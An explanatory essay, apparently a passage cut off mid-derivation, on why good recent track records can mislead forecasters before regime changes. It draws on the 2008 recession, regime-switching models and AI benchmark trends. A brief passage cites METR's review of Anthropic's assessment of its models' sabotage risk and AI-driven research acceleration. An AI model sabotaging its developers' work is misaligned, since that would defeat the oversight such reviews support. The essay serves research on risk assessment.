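# Good recent track records as false reassurance before regime change in AI

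## What are a track record and a regime change?

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI), or judge whether an AI system is safe to use, rely heavily on recent experience. Researchers fit curves to past results and extend them, and developers point to months of operation without serious trouble. This works as long as the process behind the results stays the same. Economists and statisticians call a lasting change in that process a regime change, and they have studied such changes mostly in data on growth, inflation and financial markets. A forecasting method can do well until the day of the change, so its good record gives false reassurance to anyone who takes it as a sign that no change is coming.

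### The terms

A *track record* is a method's past forecasts, or a system's past months of operation, together with how they turned out. For example, after the end of 2025 the research group Epoch AI published the results of a survey in which 421 people had forecast that year's AI progress. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

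A close forecast shows little about skill until we know how easy it was to make. The usual comparison is with a *naive forecast*, a simple prediction such as "no change" or "the average so far". After OpenAI announced its o3 model, the best FrontierMath score was 24%. A forecast of "no change" from there would have missed by about 17 points, while the median forecaster missed by less than one. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, the forecasters did only slightly better than "no change", missing by 7 points rather than 9. They did worse than "no change" on one question, the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. They predicted 2%, but the share had been about 0.45% and ended near 0.6%.

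An *error band* is the range around a forecast that should contain the outcome a stated share of the time, and forecasters usually set it from past errors. The evaluation group METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% band from 15 to 40 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the best model in January, and that she already thought her forecast much too conservative. The new measurement had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and such wide uncertainty makes it hard to check a forecast against its band. Measurement was still a problem in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and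 colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

A *regime* is a period in which the process that produces the data keeps the same parameters. The economist James Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, gives a minimal version for economic growth:

y(t) = m(s) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is growth in quarter t, s is the state of the economy (expansion or recession), m(s) is average growth in that state, and ε(t) is random noise. Statisticians call this a regime-switching model. Forecasters can't observe s directly, so they have to infer it from the growth figures. In US expansions, m is about 4.5% a year. The AI counterpart of an expansion is a stretch of years in which the best models gain roughly the same number of points a year on a common scale.

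A *structural break* is a lasting change in the parameters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then fitted two connected straight lines to the best models' abilities over time, estimating from the data where the lines met. The slope rose from 0.352 units a year before April 2024 to 0.689 afterwards, just short of the doubling that the paper had set as its threshold for an acceleration.

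A trend on a chart can also change because the method of measurement changed. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, its estimate of how long time horizons had taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, for largely the same models. The revision corrected the measurement without any change in the models' actual progress.

A break can leave the average unchanged. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012), a set of lecture slides, describes a model in which only the variance of the errors changes at the break. The central forecast can stay as good as before while every error band around it becomes wrong. The Great Moderation, the fall in the volatility of US output and inflation from about 1984, was a break in volatility. In AI, the equivalent would be progress that keeps its average pace but starts to arrive in rarer, larger jumps.

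A *tail event* is a rare, extreme outcome that the existing regime can produce without a break. Hamilton describes a school of thought that treats a recession as "nothing more than a string of unusually bad shocks", and he argues against assuming this merely because it keeps the models simple. One grave incident among billions of uses of an AI system may be a tail event if the underlying rate of such incidents has not changed, but it is an early sign of a break if the rate has risen. An observer may be unable to tell which it is on the day it happens.

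The *hazard* is the chance that a regime ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now. Hamilton found that an expansion in the United States economy had a 95% chance of continuing into the next quarter, a hazard of 5% a quarter. For AI, the hazard could be the chance that the present pace of benchmark gains ends next quarter, given that it has held so far.

### Three records and three breaks

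Three kinds of track record matter most in AI. One is the record of scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Researchers fit these formulas to smaller models, and the record is how closely the resulting predictions matched the errors of large ones.

Another kind of track record is an extrapolated benchmark trend. Ho and colleagues extended their trend line, which rises 0.55 units a year over the whole period, from a score of about 2.65 for GPT-5 in 2025 to about 4.4 in October 2028. They call this forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend.

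A track record can also be the incident rate after release, which is the number of harmful or unintended events per unit of use. Judgements of safety normally rest on other evidence as well. When METR (2025) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, the material included sample data from the company's alignment assessments and the internal evidence behind its ruling that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Such tests can cover situations that have not yet come up in ordinary use, which an incident rate cannot do.

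The breaks also differ in kind, and one kind is a speed-up in progress. The clearest recent evidence of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

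Progress can slow, for example if developers can no longer increase training compute at the old rate, a possibility that Ho and colleagues raise as a caveat to their own forecast. Harm can also jump, because incidents become more frequent or the typical incident becomes worse. This can happen even if every capability trend continues unchanged. A model improving at the usual rate may become capable enough to be useful to an attacker, and its benchmark results that month will not look unusual.

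Success at one kind of forecast is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will foresee a different kind of break. In Epoch AI's survey, the respondents whose median forecast came within a point of the actual FrontierMath score gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025. OpenAI did raise it. One event that forecasters gave a 30% chance is weak evidence against them, but the survey gives no support to the idea that people who forecast benchmarks well are also good at foreseeing danger.

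### A record that favours the wrong forecaster

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Nuño Sempere describes a case in which the worse forecaster can have the better track record. Suppose the world has a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other large catastrophe. One forecaster correctly gives it 2% every year, and another gives it 0%. The chance that 20 years pass without a catastrophe is 0.98 to the power 20, or about 67%. So about two times in three, the 0% forecaster has a perfect record after two decades, and the forecaster who gave the correct probability has a slightly worse one.

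The Brier score makes the comparison exact. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. In a quiet year the 2% forecaster scores 0.02² = 0.0004 and the 0% forecaster scores 0. In the year of a catastrophe the 2% forecaster scores 0.98² = 0.9604 and the 0% forecaster scores 1. The logarithmic score works differently: it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A quiet year costs the 2% forecaster 0.02 and a catastrophe costs 3.91. If the catastrophe comes in year 21, the records look like this:

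| | 2% forecaster | 0% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, yearly average after 20 quiet years | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Brier score, yearly average after year 21 | 0.0461 | 0.0476 |
| Logarithmic score, total after 20 quiet years | 0.40 | 0 |
| Logarithmic score, total after year 21 | 4.32 | infinite |

Sempere writes that it takes 50 years on average for a catastrophe to occur, and that "at that point" the 2% forecasters will have the poorer record. Under the Brier score, this is true just before the catastrophe but usually false just after it. The 2% forecaster scores 0.0004 worse than the 0% forecaster in each quiet year and 0.0396 better in the year of the catastrophe, so the 0% forecaster stays ahead only if more than 99 quiet years came first. The chance of that is below 14%. But the reversal is small, and a difference of 0.0015 in the average score would be hard to notice among a forecaster's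 scores on other questions.

The logarithmic score is far harsher. If the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it one chance in ten thousand gets a penalty of 9.2, and one who gave it one in a million gets 13.8. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a forecast of exactly 0% gets an infinite penalty, which no run of later successes can offset. Many people who write "0%" presumably mean "very small", and the penalty for that is finite. But the logarithmic score does not help in time either, because the 0% forecaster still ranks first on the last quiet day. The same is true under any rule that rewards honest probabilities, since such a rule must give a better score for a quiet year to whoever thought the catastrophe less likely.

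An observer can see that the lead is small, because a gap of 0.40 on the logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of 1.5 in the odds. Someone who began by trusting the two forecasters equally should favour the 0% forecaster by only 60 to 40 after 20 quiet years.

In Sempere's example, the chance of catastrophe stays fixed at 2%, so the catastrophe is a tail event rather than a structural break. The same arithmetic applies to structural breaks if we read the 2% as the chance each year that the regime ends, which one forecaster allows for and the other ignores.

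Ordinary AI forecasting has a milder form of the same bias. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Most of the predictions concern unusual events, so this record is better than it looks next to a coin flip. The report's team remarks that forecasting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". Bertrand Russell (1912) illustrated the problem in *The Problems of Philosophy* with a chicken that trusts the man who feeds it every day until he wrings its neck.

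### Accuracy within a regime and the survival of the regime

Discussions of track records often confuse whether a method is accurate in the current regime with whether that regime will last. In Hamilton's model, these questions concern different parameters. Accuracy during an expansion depends on knowing the average growth rate and the size of the noise, while the expansion's survival depends on the probability of moving into recession. Forty quarters of a single expansion provide forty observations of growth but no examples of an expansion ending. A forecaster can therefore use them to estimate the growth rate very well but the probability of recession only roughly.

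To test their AI trend line, Ho and colleagues fitted it to data up to the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The line came out slightly too low, probably because developers had meanwhile adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The researchers deliberately chose the worst date for their method, so the test does not show how often such lines fail. It does show that a line can fit past data well without indicating the change that will make it wrong.

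Evidence about whether a trend will last often has to come from outside its track record. In discussing the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) accepts as good the argument that an AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The argument uses no data from the existing trend and gives no date, and METR notes that there is little data on what shape the faster growth would take. Epoch AI published a related warning in a newsletter: extrapolation often works well for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level, but much less well for tasks that AI cannot yet do, where the newsletter's author expects most of the future economic gains.

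How much a good record should change one's view of a coming break depends on how likely the record was if a break is close, compared with how likely it was if no break is close. By Bayes's rule, the odds of a break after seeing the record equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the first likelihood to the second. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance of a break in the coming year. If the good record was half as likely with a break on the way as without one, the chance falls to about 5%, and the record is reassuring. If it was equally likely either way, the chance stays at 10%, and the record is uninformative. If it was twice as likely with a break on the way, the chance rises to about 18%, and the record is a warning.

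A good track record is reassuring only if there would be early signs of trouble, such as small incidents before large ones. If a break comes without early signs, the record is uninformative, however long it is. For a good record to be a warning, something must link it to the break, such as a developer cutting back on monitoring because nothing has gone wrong. The same record can also be evidence about one kind of break but not another. A year of steady benchmark gains is somewhat less likely if a shortage of computing power has already begun to slow progress, so it counts a little against a slowdown. It doesn't count against AI systems soon speeding up their own development, because it is about what one would expect shortly before that, and it contains no data on harm.

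## Why did good forecasts before 2008 fail to warn of the recession?

In 2007, forecasters of the US economy had a good track record. Their errors had been small for about twenty years, and the two recessions of that period had been short and mild. The recession that began in the last quarter of 2007 was the most severe since the Second World War, and few forecasters had predicted anything like it. Economists at the Federal Reserve and elsewhere have since compared the forecasts with the outcomes in detail, and their work shows fairly exactly what the good record did and did not measure.

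### The Great Moderation

Economists named the calm that began around 1984 the Great Moderation. Drawing on earlier studies, *Macroeconomic Volatility, Predictability and Uncertainty in the Great Moderation* (Campbell, 2004) put the fall in volatility at roughly 40%. According to the blog post *What Happened to the Great Moderation?* (Conversable Economist, 2014), the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 lasted eight months each, and unemployment peaked at only 7.8% after the first and 6.3% after the second. The expansion before the 1990–91 recession had lasted 92 months, compared with a post-war average of 58.

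Many economists expected the decline in volatility to last. Gadea-Rivas, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós (2014) collected some of their statements in *The Two Greatest. Great Recession vs. Great Moderation*. In 2001, Olivier Blanchard and John Simon judged a major reversal unlikely, because the decline had been so steady and broad. In 2003, Robert Lucas told the American Economic Association that the problem of preventing depressions had been "solved, for all practical purposes".

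The cause of the calm determined whether such confidence was reasonable. Hakkio's *The Great Moderation*, a history published by the Federal Reserve, describes three explanations. One is better monetary policy. From the 1980s the Federal Reserve responded more systematically to inflation, raising interest rates by more than inflation had risen, and it stopped swinging between policy that was too loose and too tight. Another is structural change. Services grew relative to manufacturing, which is more volatile, and firms learned to hold smaller inventories. The third is luck, meaning that the shocks to the economy happened to be smaller than the oil shocks of the 1970s.

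These explanations had different implications for how long the calm would last. If policy was responsible, it should last as long as the Federal Reserve kept its new approach. If the cause was structural change, it should be even more durable, since an economy does not quickly move back from services to manufacturing. If the cause was luck, the calm could end in any quarter. But all three explanations predicted small forecast errors in the meantime, so a run of small errors could not show which was right.

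Other evidence did not settle the question. Economists who fitted simple models of growth found that only the size of the shocks had changed around 1984, not average growth or its persistence from quarter to quarter. This looks like luck, but Hakkio quotes an objection by Charles Bean of the Bank of England that economists observe only the consequences of shocks, not the shocks themselves. Christopher Sims compared the problem to a kitchen fire. If someone puts the fire out quickly, the room temperature barely rises, and a person who sees only the thermometer will conclude that the fire was small. The Great Moderation included the stock market crash of 1987, the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, none of which was obviously small.

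### Error bands from the calm years

The Federal Reserve's method for measuring uncertainty depended on the economy staying calm, as its designers openly acknowledged. In November 2007 the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, was about to publish more detailed forecasts. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook from Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2007) explained how to put an error band around them.

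They collected forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation from six sources, including the Federal Reserve's staff, the Congressional Budget Office and two surveys of private forecasters. For forecasts published between 1986 and 2006, they measured the typical miss using the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between outcome and prediction. For growth, this error was 0.6 percentage points for forecasts of the current year made in the autumn, and it rose to 1.5 points for the longest forecasts, which looked ahead to the end of the third year. About 70% of outcomes had fallen within one such error of the forecast, so a forecaster could add the error to today's forecast, subtract it, and call the range between the two results a 70% band.

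The difficult choice in this method was the starting date, because a longer sample gives a more precise estimate if the economy has not changed but a misleading one if it has. Reifschneider and Tulip started in 1986 because the economy had been much more volatile before. They wrote that they were "implicitly assuming that the calm conditions since the Great Moderation will persist". They also reported that from the late 1960s to 1984, the Federal Reserve staff's typical error in forecasting growth up to a year ahead was about 60% larger than it was afterwards, and their typical error for inflation was two and a half times as large.

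Two findings in the paper may have made the bands look more reliable than they were. First, the six sources were almost equally accurate. But their errors were highly correlated, with correlations mostly between 0.75 and 0.95, and six forecasters who miss in the same direction at the same time provide little more evidence than one. Second, the bands agreed well with 5,000 simulations of a large model of the economy under random shocks, although the researchers found that the model understated the uncertainty about unemployment. They drew those shocks from the model's own errors in 1986–2006, so the two methods could agree and still both be wrong once larger shocks arrived.

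The paper is dated 19 November 2007, in the quarter when the recession began. Its conclusion warned that uncertainty could change again and that, if it did, the bands would "paint a misleading picture of the potential risks to the outlook".

### The forecasts for 2008 and 2009

Simon Potter, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, later applied these bands to the bank's own forecasts in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (2011). In October 2007, the bank's staff predicted that the economy would grow by 2.6% in 2008. The 70% band around that forecast ran from 1.3% to 3.9%. By the estimate available in 2011, the economy had shrunk by 3.3%, so the forecast was off by 5.9 percentage points.

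The unemployment forecast missed by even more relative to its error band. In April 2008 the staff expected a rate of 5.6% at the end of 2009, according to the slides for the New York Fed's *Economic Advisory Panel Meeting* (2008). Based on past errors, there was a 70% chance that the actual rate would be within 0.7 percentage points of the forecast. The actual rate was 4.4 points higher, which Potter translates into more than six million additional people out of work.

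Outcomes should fall outside a 70% band three times in ten, so the two misses are remarkable only for their size. If growth errors followed a normal distribution with a typical size of 1.3 points, a shortfall of 5.9 points or more would have a probability of about 1 in 350,000. If the typical error were 60% larger, as it was before 1984, the probability would be about 1 in 440. The normal distribution is a doubtful assumption so far from the centre, but the choice of sample alone changes the estimated probability by a factor of about 800.

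The growth comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters. Potter pointed out in a reply to readers that the official estimate for 2008 was at first only mildly negative, and that statisticians lowered it to -3.3% over the next three years. Against the early figure, the miss would have been closer to three points than to six. Reifschneider and Tulip calculated past errors from early estimates, so their band was not designed for an outcome revised this heavily. Unemployment figures are hardly revised, so Potter considers them the better test. The staff's inflation forecasts were about as accurate as usual.

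In addition to using the bands, the staff estimated the risk of worse outcomes, which they considered substantial by the standards of the Great Moderation. Even so, until the autumn of 2008 they did not put the probability of a recession as deep as the actual one above 15%. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist on the bank's advisory panel, pointed out that US share prices had fallen as far as share prices had in countries that later suffered depressions. Adding this relationship to the calculation raised the probability to about 50%. The data for this relationship came from other countries, and the US record of the previous two decades contained nothing comparable. By November the staff had raised their unemployment forecast for the end of 2009 to 8.1%, about two points below the eventual figure.

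Potter identifies three mistakes. The staff looked for convincing evidence that houses were overvalued and, finding none, played down the risk of a large fall in prices. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had challenged a modelling assumption in that work as early as June 2005. The staff also paid too little attention to new kinds of mortgage finance, and they underestimated how far trouble in the financial system could feed back into the rest of the economy. But Potter calls complacency the biggest failure, and attributes it to the "apparent ease of maintaining financial and economic stability" during the Great Moderation. He thinks complacency did the most harm through the decisions of people in financial markets, who borrowed more as the calm went on.

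This is an insider's retrospective judgement, and complacency is hard to measure. Survey evidence also partly contradicts the judgement. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks its members each quarter how likely output is to fall in the next quarter. Campbell found that these probabilities did not drop significantly after 1984, although a simple statistical model of growth implied that they should have dropped sharply. His data end in 2003, so they don't cover the last years of the housing boom, but at least until then, professional forecasters had not stopped expecting recessions. Potter's reply to his readers suggests that the complacency was about how deep a recession could be, since very few economists predicted one this deep, even among those who assumed that a recession was coming.

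### The same model with two histories

*The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession* (Ng and Tambalotti, 2012) tests how much of the surprise came from treating the calm as permanent. It uses two versions of a standard model, of the type that central banks use, to forecast growth, inflation and interest rates for 2008 and 2009. For the first version, the paper estimates everything from data for the Great Moderation, from the end of 1984 to the end of 2007. For the second, it keeps the same description of how the economy responds to shocks but estimates the size of the shocks from data going back to 1954.

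The design is useful because the two versions differ in only one assumption. The second still allows that policy and the structure of the economy may well have improved permanently in the 1980s, but it doesn't assume that shocks would stay as small as they were in the following decades.

The recession was "entirely off the radar" of the model when it used shocks from the calm period, and unlikely but far from impossible when it used shocks from the longer period. According to MacroBusiness' *The Great Modulation*, an article that describes the chart, the two versions had similar central forecasts but differed in the width of the bands around them.

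With the longer history, a bank or a government would have known that a deep recession was among the things to prepare for, but not that one was coming in 2008. Ng and Tambalotti ran the experiment after the recession, when it was easy to see that the older data mattered. In 2007 there were respectable reasons to leave them out. The experiment also depends on having a rougher period to go back to. Someone who sets error bands for AI progress from the last few years of benchmark results makes the same assumption as the short-sample version of the experiment, and may have no equivalent of the 1950s and 1970s to check it against.

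### Smaller errors and less skill

Forecasters' good record before the recession was also less impressive than it looked. Their errors shrank during the Great Moderation, but the errors of naive forecasts shrank faster.

D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2009), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, measured this by re-creating forecasts as they would have looked at the time. For each month from 1970 on, they estimated several models from the previous ten years of data and forecast up to a year ahead. Their naive forecast was in effect the average change over those ten years. Their most elaborate model, the factor model, predicted a series from its own past and a few common factors extracted from 131 economic series. They divided each model's mean squared error by that of the naive forecast. A ratio below 1 means that the model has skill, because it is more accurate than the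 naive forecast.

For industrial production a year ahead, the factor model's ratio was 0.43 in 1971–84 and 1.22 in 1985–2002. Combining the ratios with the naive errors gives the typical error of each method, in percentage points:

| Forecast 12 months ahead | Naive, 1971–84 | Factor model, 1971–84 | Naive, 1985–2002 | Factor model, 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in industrial production | 6.58 | 4.31 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
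| Change in consumer price inflation | 3.07 | 2.04 | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| Change in the unemployment rate | 1.56 | 1.16 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Growth in employment | 3.03 | 2.12 | 1.75 | 1.48 |

The factor model's errors shrank in every row, but for production and inflation the model went from much better than the naive forecast to slightly worse. Someone who followed only its errors would have seen the improvement and missed this loss of skill. Employment forecasts kept some of their advantage over the naive forecast.

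Forecasts that used human judgement also became less accurate relative to naive forecasts. Before 1985, the Federal Reserve staff and the Survey of Professional Forecasters had clearly beaten naive forecasts of output and inflation. For the period after that, D'Agostino and colleagues could not distinguish their accuracy from that of a naive forecast beyond the current quarter. Reifschneider and Tulip found a similar result in their own sample. At longer horizons, the typical forecast error was about as large as the ordinary variation of the series, so the forecasts contained little information beyond the long-run average.

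Campbell reached a similar result by a different route. He divided the variance of growth into the part that professional forecasters had predicted and the part that surprised them:

variance of growth = variance of the predicted part + variance of the surprises

Before the Great Moderation, the predicted part made up about 30% of the total variance, and afterwards it was close to zero. Roughly, if the variance before 1984 was 100, then 30 was predictable and 70 was surprise. A 40% fall in volatility reduces the total variance to 36, nearly all of it surprise. The typical surprise is the square root of its variance, so it falls from 8.4 to 6, or by about 28%. Forecasters' errors did shrink, but by less than the economy's volatility.

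Forecasters had not necessarily become worse at their work. If the Federal Reserve was responding well to every predictable movement in output and inflation, it would have removed those movements and left only the unpredictable ones, as Reifschneider and Tulip point out about their own results. Either way, for someone judging a forecaster, twenty years of small errors were mostly evidence of an easy period.

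Skill at forecasting in ordinary times might not have helped much anyway. Ng and Wright (2013) surveyed US business cycles and found that recessions that start in the financial system differ from those caused by supply shocks or monetary policy. They think this helps explain why predictors that work well at some times do poorly at others. Twenty years of forecasts had covered only two mild recessions, so they could hardly have tested anyone's ability to predict the consequences of a banking crisis.

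### Did the regime end in 2008?

The usual explanation is that a regime ended without anyone noticing, which fits early estimates of volatility better than later ones. *Is the Great Moderation Over?* (Clark, 2009) used data up to mid-2009 to estimate the economy's volatility in each quarter, and found that growth had become volatile enough to reverse much of the Great Moderation. But Hakkio reports that when Clark later updated his estimates, volatility had returned to roughly its level before the crisis.

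Gadea-Rivas and colleagues formally tested whether the Great Moderation had ended, using data from 1953 to 2013. They predicted each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's, used the size of the errors to measure volatility, and searched for the date at which volatility had changed. They still found a clear break in 1984. An end to the Great Moderation should have produced a second break around 2008, so they also used methods that allow several breaks, and concluded that output volatility had remained low. The published version, *Great Moderation and Great Recession* (Gadea, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós, 2018), reached the same conclusion.

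Such tests have little power near the end of a sample, where a new regime would have produced only a few observations, as the three researchers acknowledged in a column for VoxEU. They therefore extended the data with hypothetical quarters that resembled the recession, and found that the Great Moderation would have survived even if the recession had gone on for a considerable time. This makes their conclusion more robust, but it can also count against the method, because a test that would still indicate calm during a much longer recession is slow to detect that calm has ended.

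*The business cycle is alive and well* (Stock, 2019) reports that the standard deviation of annual US growth was 1.5 percentage points in 1984–2007 and 1.8 points from 2008 to mid-2018. The difference is not statistically significant, even though the second period includes the whole crisis. The expansion that followed was slightly less volatile than the three before it. Stock also estimated a model of 248 economic series on data up to 2007 and found that its relationships still held for most of them in the following decade, even for housing. Productivity was an exception, growing more slowly than the model implied. Stock and Watson (2012) had attributed the severity of the recession to unusually large movements in familiar factors and found no sign of a new kind of shock. Outside the United States, Charles, Darné and Ferrara, in *Does the Great Recession imply the end of the Great Moderation?*,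 found that the recession had a dramatic but brief effect on growth in a set of advanced economies and no effect on its volatility.

Some studies have been read as evidence that the recession ended the Great Moderation. Gadea-Rivas and colleagues cite Keating and Valcarcel, who studied eight countries over 140 years and concluded that the crisis had wiped out the gains in stability in almost all of them. Gadea-Rivas and colleagues also argue that Ng and Tambalotti's results imply the regime had ended, because a model of a permanent Great Moderation should have been able to account for the recession. That inference seems too strong. Ng and Tambalotti's calm-period model could also have failed because twenty-three years are too few to show how large rare shocks can be. On balance, the data up to 2018 favour the view that the recession was a tail event within a regime that continued.

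If so, the 1986–2006 error bands were about right for most years, and people were mistaken in what they assumed about the remaining 30%. Cúrdia, Del Negro and Greenwald replaced the normal distribution in a standard model with one that allows rare, large shocks. The data from 1964 to 2011 strongly favoured the change, even when they left out the recession. So some evidence that extreme shocks were more common than the usual models assumed was available before 2008. In *Uncertainty and the Economy*, Bekaert, Engstrom and Ermolov (2024) describe the Great Moderation as a period when ordinary shocks became smaller, while a kind of uncertainty about demand that is weighted towards bad outcomes played a larger role. An economy like that produces many quiet years with small forecast errors, and rare bad years that fall far outside the bands.

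The right response depends on whether the recession was a regime change or a tail event. A forecaster who believed that the regime had ended would have widened every band after 2008 and so overstated the uncertainty of the following decade. If the recession was a tail event, the forecaster should have kept the middle of the distribution and given more probability to extreme outcomes. Stock does something like this when he estimates the risk of another recession. His models, which assume normally distributed shocks, gave a probability of a third to just over 40% within two years if growth followed official projections. He treats these figures as lower bounds because recessions have usually started with large surprises.

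Whether the shock ended the regime or only interrupted it matters less for what anyone could have learned from the track record in 2007. In either case, small errors in quiet years were very little evidence of how large a rare shock would be, and the harm to people who lost their jobs was the same.

The same uncertainty returned with the pandemic. Output collapsed in 2020 and recovered almost as fast, which pushed its measured volatility to a post-war high (Aviva Investors, 2022). Aviva expected volatility to subside but saw valid reasons to think the Great Moderation might be over, because several of its supposed causes seemed to be reversing. A similar assessment in Advisor Perspectives (2024) reported that many measures of output and inflation had been more volatile since the pandemic. Both are investment commentaries and contain no formal test for a break. A few extreme quarters dominate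 any measure of volatility that includes them, as they did in Clark's estimates of 2009, so the high readings of 2022 are weak evidence that the regime had changed.

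## What does a long run without a break say about the chance of one?

A long run without a break can mean that the regime is stable or that a break is overdue, depending on the hazard, which is the chance that the regime ends in the next period. If the hazard is known and constant, the length of the run doesn't change the chance of a break. If the hazard is constant but unknown, a long run is reassuring because it suggests that the hazard is low. If the hazard rises as the regime gets older, a break can become more likely over the years, even though the long run is also evidence of a low hazard.

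### Hamilton's two-state model

Economists usually study these questions with the regime-switching model. In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, Hamilton (1989) fitted it to US output since the Second World War and found that growth had repeatedly shifted from a positive to a negative rate. He suggested that these shifts could define recessions objectively, and estimated that a typical recession permanently lowered output by 3%.

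The model combines the growth equation from the first section, in which each state has its own average growth, with a rule for moving between the states. The rule is a Markov chain. As Song and Woźniak (2020) explain in *Markov Switching*, the next state depends only on the present state and a set of transition probabilities, so it makes no difference how long the economy has been in its present state. Hamilton's later survey gives these values, based on the official dates of US recessions between 1947 and 2004:

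| | Expansion | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth, % a year | 4.5 | −1.2 |
| Chance of continuing into the next quarter | 95% | 78% |

In both states, the noise around the average has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. A single growth figure therefore rarely settles which state the economy is in, and Hamilton's filter combines the evidence from many quarters. It repeats three steps each quarter:

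1. Predict the state before the new figure arrives. The probability of an expansion is 0.95 times last quarter's probability of an expansion plus 0.22 times last quarter's probability of a recession.
2. Work out how likely the new growth figure would be in an expansion (call this f₁) and in a recession (f₂).
3. Update the prediction by Bayes's rule. If P was the predicted probability of an expansion, the new one is P × f₁ / (P × f₁ + (1 − P) × f₂).

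Suppose we begin with no data on the present state. In the long run the economy spends 81% of its time in expansion, so that is the starting probability. Growth then comes in at exactly 4.5%, quarter after quarter, which is a perfect result for anyone who forecast that the expansion would go on. Each such figure is about 3.8 times as likely in an expansion as in a recession, and the filter gives these results:

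| Quarters in a row with 4.5% growth | Probability that the economy is in expansion now | Chance of recession next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 19% |
| 1 | 94% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 97% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 6.3% |
| 40 | 98% | 6.3% |

The first few good quarters help to rule out a recession that has already begun. After about a year, even thirty-six more perfect forecasts barely change either figure. The chance of a recession next quarter is 0.05 × P + 0.78 × (1 − P), where P is now the updated probability of an expansion. Higher growth would raise P, but the chance of a recession would not fall below 5%, its value when P is 1.

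Knowing the present state also quickly becomes less useful as we forecast further ahead. Someone who is certain that the economy is expanding today should put the chance of a recession at 5% next quarter, 13% a year from now and 17% two years from now. The two-year figure is close to the long-run share of time in recession, about 19%, which is what they would forecast if they knew nothing about the present state.

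The filter has a very good track record. Since 2005, Hamilton has published its estimate for each quarter about four months after the quarter's date, without revising it later, and the estimates have closely followed the official recession dates. But this is a record of recognising recessions that have already started. Hamilton writes in the same survey that, according to economic theory, recessions should be "difficult or impossible to predict".

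### A known and constant hazard

Suppose we know for certain that a regime has a hazard of 2% a quarter. Its chance of lasting another 20 quarters is 67%, the same as for 20 years at the 2% yearly risk in Sempere's example, so the chance of a switch within five years is 33%. This holds whether the regime began last month or thirty years ago. Because we already know the hazard, a long run gives us no reason to think a break is less likely or overdue.

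In practice, the hazard is hard to know. Hamilton's survey gives a second set of estimates, based only on output figures and not on the official recession dates, in which an expansion has a 92% chance of continuing into the next quarter. He describes this as very similar to the 95% in the first set. The two are similar enough for describing past recessions, but over five years a hazard of 5% a quarter gives a 64% chance that the expansion ends, and a hazard of 8% gives 81%.

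In Hamilton's two-state model, the economy moves back and forth between recession and expansion, but AI progress may not return to its old pace after a structural break. Hamilton describes an alternative by the statistician Siddhartha Chib, in which a regime continues with some probability each period and otherwise gives way to a new regime with new parameters. The chance of a break is calculated the same way, but forecasting is harder because data from the present regime don't reveal the parameters of the next. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann proposed learning from the size and duration of earlier breaks, which requires a history with several breaks.

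### A constant but unknown hazard

Hamilton's filter takes the hazard as given. *A Markov-Switching Model of Inflation in Australia* (1996), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, notes that the filter's estimates depend on the parameter values supplied to it. Someone who doesn't know the hazard has to estimate it, and a long calm is useful evidence for that estimate. A regime with a hazard of 30% a year has an 8% chance of lasting seven years, while one with a hazard of 2% has an 87% chance.

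Laplace's rule turns this reasoning into a number. Call the yearly hazard h, and suppose that before seeing any data we consider every value of h from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of n years without a break is (1 − h)ⁿ. By Bayes's rule, the probability density of h after n calm years is

(n + 1) × (1 − h)ⁿ

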